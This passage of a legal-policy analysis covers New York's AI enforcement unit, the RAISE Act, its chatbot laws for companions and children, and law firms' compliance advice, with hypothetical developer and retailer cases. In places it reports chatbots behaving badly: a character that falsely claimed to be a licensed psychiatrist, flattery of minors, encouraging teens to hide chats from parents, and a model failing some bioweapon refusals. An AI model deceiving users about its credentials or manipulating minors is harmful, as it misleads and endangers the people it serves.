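The start date is disputed. Yanes and LaCasse gave 1 January 2027, as did Levy (2026) in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, an Associated Press report from the day Hochul signed the law. Three weeks later, James's announcement of the ASSET unit gave June. The June date is the better guide to when enforcement will begin because it is more recent and comes from the office that will bring the cases. That office also knows the law well because it worked closely on the bill with its sponsor,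 according to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill*.

The wording may make the law harder to enforce than one would expect from its penalties. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that several categories are broad or undefined, and asked "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". For example, if a chatbot tells a 15-year-old that her essay is excellent, it could be hard to tell whether that is flattery or a fair assessment. The Business Council complained that an earlier version of the bill covered tutoring software, coding assistants and shopping assistants. The final exemptions address only part of that complaint, since many such tools can discuss other subjects.

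Age checks are easier to judge, because if a company offers a prohibited feature without checking the user's age, the unit does not have to prove that a child used it. The first cases under this law will probably be about missing age checks or obvious content such as sexual conversations. The unit can leave disputes over flattery until it has a clearer example.

### Intimate images and the FAIR Business Practices Act

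The law on distributing intimate images, real or AI-generated, is the hardest of the unit's laws to assess. News reports of James's announcement don't give the law's start date or penalties. The obvious defendant is the person who shares the image. A company that supplies the image generator may not have distributed anything, so the unit might need to use section 349 against the company, for instance by arguing that it sold a tool without reasonable safeguards.

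The FAIR Business Practices Act added bans on unfair and abusive practices to section 349. James can probably use the new bans only for conduct since 17 February 2026, when they took effect, but she can still use the ban on deception for earlier statements.

This law allows the unit to act against harmful chatbot features before June. The unit could argue that it is unfair for a chatbot to encourage a lonely teenager to hide their conversations from their parents, even if the company never lied about it. The company would reply that if the feature were already illegal, legislators would not have needed a new law with a later start date. The unit might prefer to wait a few months for the clearer rule.

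The table compares the five laws. The numbers of companies are rough estimates, apart from the wording of each law's scope.

| Law | Who is covered | Rough number | Start | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developers; smaller ones have duties but fall outside the penalty clause | 8 to 15 large developers | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
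| Companion chatbot law | Operators of AI companions | Dozens, perhaps hundreds | 5 November 2025 | $15,000 a day |
| Child chatbot law | Providers of most chatbots that can discuss general topics | Hundreds or thousands | June 2027 | $25,000 per violation |
| Intimate image law | People who distribute harmful intimate images | Unknown | Not reported | Not reported |
| Section 349, as amended by the FAIR Business Practices Act | Almost all businesses that deal with New Yorkers | Hundreds of thousands | 17 February 2026 for unfair and abusive practices | $5,000 per violation, or $10,000 if the consumer is a senior citizen |

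The RAISE Act has received most of the attention, but legislators have since shifted their focus from AI developers to how companies use AI. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) describes this shift in the 2026 session's bills on companion chatbots, pricing and employment. Even if there were 30 large frontier developers, the chatbot laws would probably cover at least ten times as many companies.

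### Which cases are likeliest

What follows is an inference from the laws' reach, dates and penalties, since James has not said which cases the unit will bring first.

Deception cases under section 349 are the most likely. The law is already in force, covers past statements and applies to every company the unit might investigate. New York's lawyers can also model their cases on the other states' suits against OpenAI. Scams are another good candidate because they harm consumers directly and James has made them a priority, although the people behind a fake celebrity video may be abroad and hard to identify. An ordinary business that exaggerates what its AI product can do is much easier to sue.

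Companion chatbot cases come next. Investigators can test many products cheaply, and a daily penalty gives companies a reason to settle quickly. A case about a user's suicide would attract more attention but take longer, because the unit would want the conversation logs and the company would dispute what it knew.

The unit could file a first lawsuit under the child chatbot law in the second half of 2027. It would have about six months to do so, and companies may change their products shortly before the deadline. If James is already investigating a chatbot company, she could add a claim under the new law to a broader consumer protection case, which is quicker than starting a new one.

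A RAISE Act lawsuit in 2027 is less likely than not. There are few possible defendants, most of them have large legal departments, and the simplest violations, such as a late registration or an incomplete framework, are easy to fix after a letter from the state. The unit could still investigate several of these companies without suing any. It may start with the documents they publish in January, since it can read those without a referral from the DFS office.

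A serious incident could change this quickly. If a frontier model caused deaths, or a whistleblower showed that a company had hidden an incident, James would have a strong case and public pressure to bring it. She would probably still add a section 349 claim if the company had misled its customers. That would let her seek more than the RAISE Act's maximum penalty, and the case could continue if a court or Congress blocked the Act.

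## What companies that develop or deploy AI are advised to do

For 2027, the law firms mostly advise companies to make sure they can prove what they have told the public about their AI. Large frontier developers also have specific duties under the RAISE Act from 1 January. A retailer that buys a chatbot does not have those duties, but it is still responsible for what the chatbot tells customers.

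The law firms' advice varies in detail. Crowell & Moring told businesses on 5 November to prepare for new legislation as well as more investigations. Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) advised them to assess their compliance programmes, follow state developments and engage experienced counsel. Benesch and WilmerHale gave more practical advice. Davis Wright Tremaine (DWT) provided the most detailed checklist, but it covers only the RAISE Act.

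### Safety claims and voluntary commitments

Benesch advised companies to describe their consumer-facing AI clearly and accurately. This is the best supported advice because a gap between public claims and internal knowledge is central to most of the 2026 lawsuits against OpenAI. Companies have also had notice since December 2025, when 42 attorneys general demanded that 13 technology companies test their chatbots for safety and issue warnings about them, according to Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By the Numbers*.

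A company that corrects a claim early can also choose the new wording itself. Gibson Dunn listed marketing restrictions among the terms that James's office increasingly sought in 2025.

Companies need to check their chatbots' answers as well as their advertisements, because the answers can also be false claims. Pennsylvania's complaint against Character.AI describes a chatbot character called Emilie that presented itself as a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. Troutman Pepper Locke reported that the platform had logged about 45,500 user interactions with the character.

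WilmerHale told companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check those commitments against their duties under state and local law and their statements to officials. A state can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive claim, and a large frontier developer that puts the promise in its RAISE Act framework is legally required to keep it. Less evidence from real cases supports this advice. California's suit relies partly on OpenAI's assurances about how it controlled its tests, but none of the 2026 suits seems to depend on a company telling Congress one thing and its customers another.

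Some commitments are voluntary only in name because a state has leverage over the company. To create a for-profit company, OpenAI needed approval from the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who used that power to obtain safety restrictions, including an independent board member concerned only with safety. Benesch's *If You Run, I Will Chase* (2026) said this was unlikely to happen again because OpenAI's structure is so unusual, but advised AI companies to look for other points where a state has leverage over them.

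### Records of tests and incidents

Benesch's lawyers advised companies to list their AI systems, rank them by risk, and keep records of how staff designed, tested and monitored each one. They wrote that such records can significantly affect the outcome of a case. WilmerHale's lawyers told companies to check how long they keep documents and how they would respond to a demand for them.

James's June subpoena to OpenAI demanded slides, metrics, internal notes and memos, according to Hoodline's *New York Legal Blitz Puts San Francisco’s OpenAI on the Hot Seat* (2026). A state might want similar records from other companies, so an engineer's rough note could matter as much as the official safety report.

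Good records can help a company defend itself under the RAISE Act's good-faith exception, since test results from the time are the obvious evidence that a statement was reasonable. But records can also show that managers knew about a danger and did nothing, which gives a company a reason to write less down. Deleting documents late is worse, because courts can penalise a company for destroying relevant records once it expects a lawsuit. A company should settle its retention rules before anyone investigates it.

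In February 2026, a federal court in New York held in *United States v. Heppner* that a defendant's exchanges with a publicly available AI platform about his case were not covered by attorney-client privilege, which keeps communications with a lawyer confidential, or by the similar protection for a lawyer's trial preparation. Troutman's lawyers expect the ruling to affect attorney general investigations too. If an employee asks a public chatbot whether an incident was reportable, the state may be able to demand the conversation. The court ruled as it did partly because the exchanges were not confidential and no lawyer was involved, so a private tool that staff use on a lawyer's instructions might be treated differently.

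### Contracts with AI suppliers

Many companies buy their AI from vendors, but Benesch's lawyers warned that "companies, not vendors, remain responsible for compliance." They recommended contracts with audit rights and a clear division of responsibility. Massachusetts's official advisory on AI supports their warning. Crowell & Moring noted that it covers developers, suppliers and users. An attorney general can still sue the deployer even if a contract settles which company ultimately pays.

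In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answers. The decision doesn't bind American courts. Companies that deploy chatbots still face legal risk, but states have rarely acted on it, and none of the twelve state lawsuits of 2026 was against a company that had only bought a chatbot.

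### Answering an attorney general

Many companies first learn of an investigation when a single state sends them a subpoena. Others hear from outside counsel that a coalition is already coordinating one, according to an article Reuters (2026) published in April. In both cases companies may have little time to organise, so Cleary Gottlieb advised them to engage experienced counsel as soon as they learn that a state may be interested.

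WilmerHale also told companies to review pending investigations and settlement talks before the new attorneys general take office. A company close to a settlement in Texas or Iowa, for example, has to decide whether to finish it with the outgoing attorney general or wait for a successor who may want different terms.

Crowell & Moring describes approaching regulators "early and often" to narrow an investigation and avoid litigation. Benesch goes further and advises companies to bring problems to the attorney general before any demand arrives. The title of its alert comes from a Democratic attorney general who told the firm's lawyers, "If you run, I will chase." The lawyers argue that the state will eventually get the information, so a company that hides it only loses goodwill. They add that a company can cooperate without accepting the state's arguments.

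Bonta's suit against OpenAI is consistent with this advice, since he complains in it about the company's thin answers to his subpoenas. But the Hugging Face attack was so serious that he might have sued anyway. Benesch's evidence also comes from attorneys general, who naturally want companies to cooperate.

Voluntarily reporting a problem can also hurt a company. State investigations frequently precede private class actions, according to Morgan Lewis' *AI Enforcement Accelerates as Federal Policy Stalls and States Step In* (2026), and what a company admits to a state may help the private plaintiffs. Benesch's advice is therefore strongest when the state would probably find out anyway, for instance because dozens of employees know. A company that finds a small flaw before it hurts anyone could reasonably fix it, keep a record and not report it unless a law requires it to.

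When several states investigate at once, a company also has to avoid contradicting itself. A simple precaution is to have one person keep a copy of every answer and check new answers against the earlier ones.

### Staff who report concerns

Neither Benesch's list of steps nor DWT's checklist mentions staff who raise concerns. Attorneys general have paid more attention to whistleblowers than these firms have, as James's September appeal to AI workers showed.

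The RAISE Act does not ban retaliation against workers who report problems, but other laws do. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects workers who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial danger to public health or safety. California's frontier AI law protects employees who manage the most serious safety risks and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

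The omission matters because whistleblowers' accounts are among the main evidence in the October lawsuits. A company should check that its confidentiality agreements allow staff to contact the government, and it should have someone with authority answer internal warnings. An engineer who gets a serious answer has less reason to go to James, and the company has a chance to fix the problem sooner.

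### A large frontier developer in January 2027

Suppose a privately owned developer's revenue grew from $430 million in 2025 to $620 million in 2026. The RAISE Act uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so the company becomes "large" on 1 January 2027, the day the Act takes effect. Its accountants may not have finalized the 2026 figures by then, so it has to decide in December, from estimates, whether to prepare.

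A company covered by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* needs a published safety framework and a disclosure statement on file with the DFS office by 1 January. The statement could take weeks to assemble, because a private company must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has held such a stake in the past five years. It must also name three contacts for government questions. These people should know what to do if the ASSET unit calls.

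The company plans to release a new model on 20 January and must publish a transparency report by then. It doesn't need to publish one for models it released in 2026 unless it substantially modifies them, but its framework must cover them.

A draft of the launch announcement states that the new model "refuses all requests for help with biological weapons". In the company's December tests, the model refused 986 of 1,000 such requests. The sentence is false, and because it concerns a catastrophic risk, both the RAISE Act and section 349 cover it. The company could publish the actual result with a short description of the test. Before release, it should also find out what the model did in the other 14 cases, since correcting the announcement does not make the model safer.

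DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) recommends that a company have a procedure for telling an ordinary bug from a "critical safety incident" in time to report the incident within the 72-hour deadline. An engineer on a night shift can't make that judgement alone, so someone with legal and technical support has to be on call. If the company blacks out parts of its January report, it must keep the full text until January 2032.

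DWT's lawyers also suggest asking the DFS office to accept less frequent summaries of the risks from models used inside the company. Without an agreement, the first summary would probably be due by the end of March. Fewer summaries would save the company work but give officials less warning of a dangerous model.

A company that runs a consumer chatbot must also prepare for New York's child chatbot law by June. Democratic attorneys general told Benesch's lawyers that child safety was their main concern about AI, so the law deserves attention well before the deadline.

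### A retailer with a bought-in chatbot

Suppose a retail chain with $300 million in annual sales licenses a customer service chatbot that its supplier built on another company's frontier model. By DWT's reading, the retailer is not a frontier developer, so the requirements for DFS registration, the safety framework, the transparency report and the 72-hour deadline would not apply to it, even if its sales passed $500 million.

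The Act may affect the retailer indirectly. Falcon Rappaport & Berkman expects companies outside the Act's scope to notice it when they vet their suppliers. From January the retailer's staff can read the model developer's published framework for free, although they will learn little from it about whether the chatbot describes the returns policy correctly.

That is the more likely problem. Suppose the chatbot tells 400 New York customers that they have 90 days to return goods, when the policy allows 30. If a court treated each answer as a separate violation of section 349, the maximum penalty would be $2 million. If the contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees of $120,000, the retailer would have to pay at least $1.88 million of that. A judge would probably order far less for an honest mistake that the retailer corrected quickly, but the limit on the supplier's liability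 is still worth negotiating.

Audit rights are less useful to a company of this size, because it has no specialists who could examine a frontier model. It would gain more from a contract that gives it the chat logs and requires the supplier to give notice before changing the model and to help answer a subpoena.

The retailer should also ask whether the supplier trains models on customers' conversations. Some states now require privacy notices to disclose such training, according to Troutman's lawyers, and New Jersey has sent companies letters about inaccurate notices. A chain that sells online may have to follow these rules even if all its shops are in New York.

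Personal discounts carry a separate risk, because New York's algorithmic pricing law may require a notice if the chatbot uses a customer's data to set a price. In January 2026, James announced an investigation of the grocery delivery company Instacart over its use of algorithmic pricing. In June, legislators passed the One Fair Price Act, which would ban "surveillance pricing", or setting individual prices from personal data. The bill was awaiting the governor's signature when Troutman's lawyers wrote about it in August. The retailer should check its status before turning on personalised offers.

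By June the retailer also needs to know whether its chatbot is narrow enough for the child chatbot law's customer service exemption. In the spring, staff could type in 200 messages unrelated to customer service, such as homework questions or remarks about being lonely. If the chatbot carries on the conversation after 12 of them, the retailer can't safely rely on the exemption. It could ask the supplier to restrict the chatbot further or add age checks. Restricting it is probably cheaper, and shoppers would not have to prove their age to ask about a refund. Staff would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. It is unclear how many failures a court would tolerate.

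The table lists what each company should have ready. Some of the retailer's items are sensible precautions and not legal duties.

| Date | Large frontier developer | Retailer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement, published framework, 72-hour reporting procedure, safety claims checked against tests | Chatbot's answers checked against shop policies, access to chat logs, pricing notice if needed |
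| End of March | First summary of risks from internal use, unless the DFS office agrees to another schedule | Revised supplier contract, first test with unrelated requests |
| June 2027 | Age checks on its consumer chatbot, with prohibited features off for children and unchecked users | Chatbot restricted to customer service, or age checks |

### How useful the advice is

Statutes require the large developer to do most of what is on DWT's checklist. They require much less of the retailer, which must deal honestly with customers, keep data reasonably secure, give a pricing notice in some cases and, from June, either keep any chatbot narrow or make it follow the rules on children. The retailer could do most of this without a special AI programme.

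Checking claims against tests and keeping the results is worthwhile in every state because it prepares a company for an ordinary consumer protection case, and it would remain useful if Congress or a court blocked the RAISE Act. An inventory of AI systems is also useful, mainly because it may turn up a system riskier than the chatbot. Regulators are paying particular attention to AI that handles sensitive data or makes consequential decisions about people, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Put Businesses on Notice* (2026). If the retailer also uses AI to screen job applicants, it should probably examine that system first.

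Other advice, such as "monitor state AG activity" and "engage experienced counsel", is generic enough to fit an alert about food labelling. A company that has received a subpoena should hire a lawyer, but that advice doesn't help a company decide what to change before it gets a subpoena. The retailer can skip the weekly news about attorneys general and ask its usual lawyer to check for new laws a few times a year.

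Companies should also check the alerts against the law itself. Troutman's lawyers wrote that New York's frontier law gives enforcement to the Department of Financial Services, but the attorney general brings the lawsuits. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* says the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, so a company that relied on an alert about the first version would overestimate its maximum penalties tenfold.

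A more basic objection is that all this advice protects companies from liability more than it protects users from harm. This is clearly true of some of it. A higher liability limit in the retailer's contract changes who pays after a customer is misled, and a narrower subpoena keeps facts from the state. A developer can also fix a false safety claim by deleting it without changing the product.

The usual reply, that accurate claims and tested safeguards help both sides, is convincing when a company tests its product and acts on the results. Parents who know that a chatbot failed a safety test can keep their children off it, and a developer that investigates its 14 failures may prevent a disaster. But a law that only prohibits deception could discourage testing, because a company that never looks for a danger will have no internal report that contradicts its advertising.

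New York's laws partly correct this, because they require large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments and ban unfair practices even when a company has made no false statement. If courts accept Arizona's argument that selling an inadequately tested chatbot can itself be unfair, companies will have a stronger legal reason to test their products before selling them.
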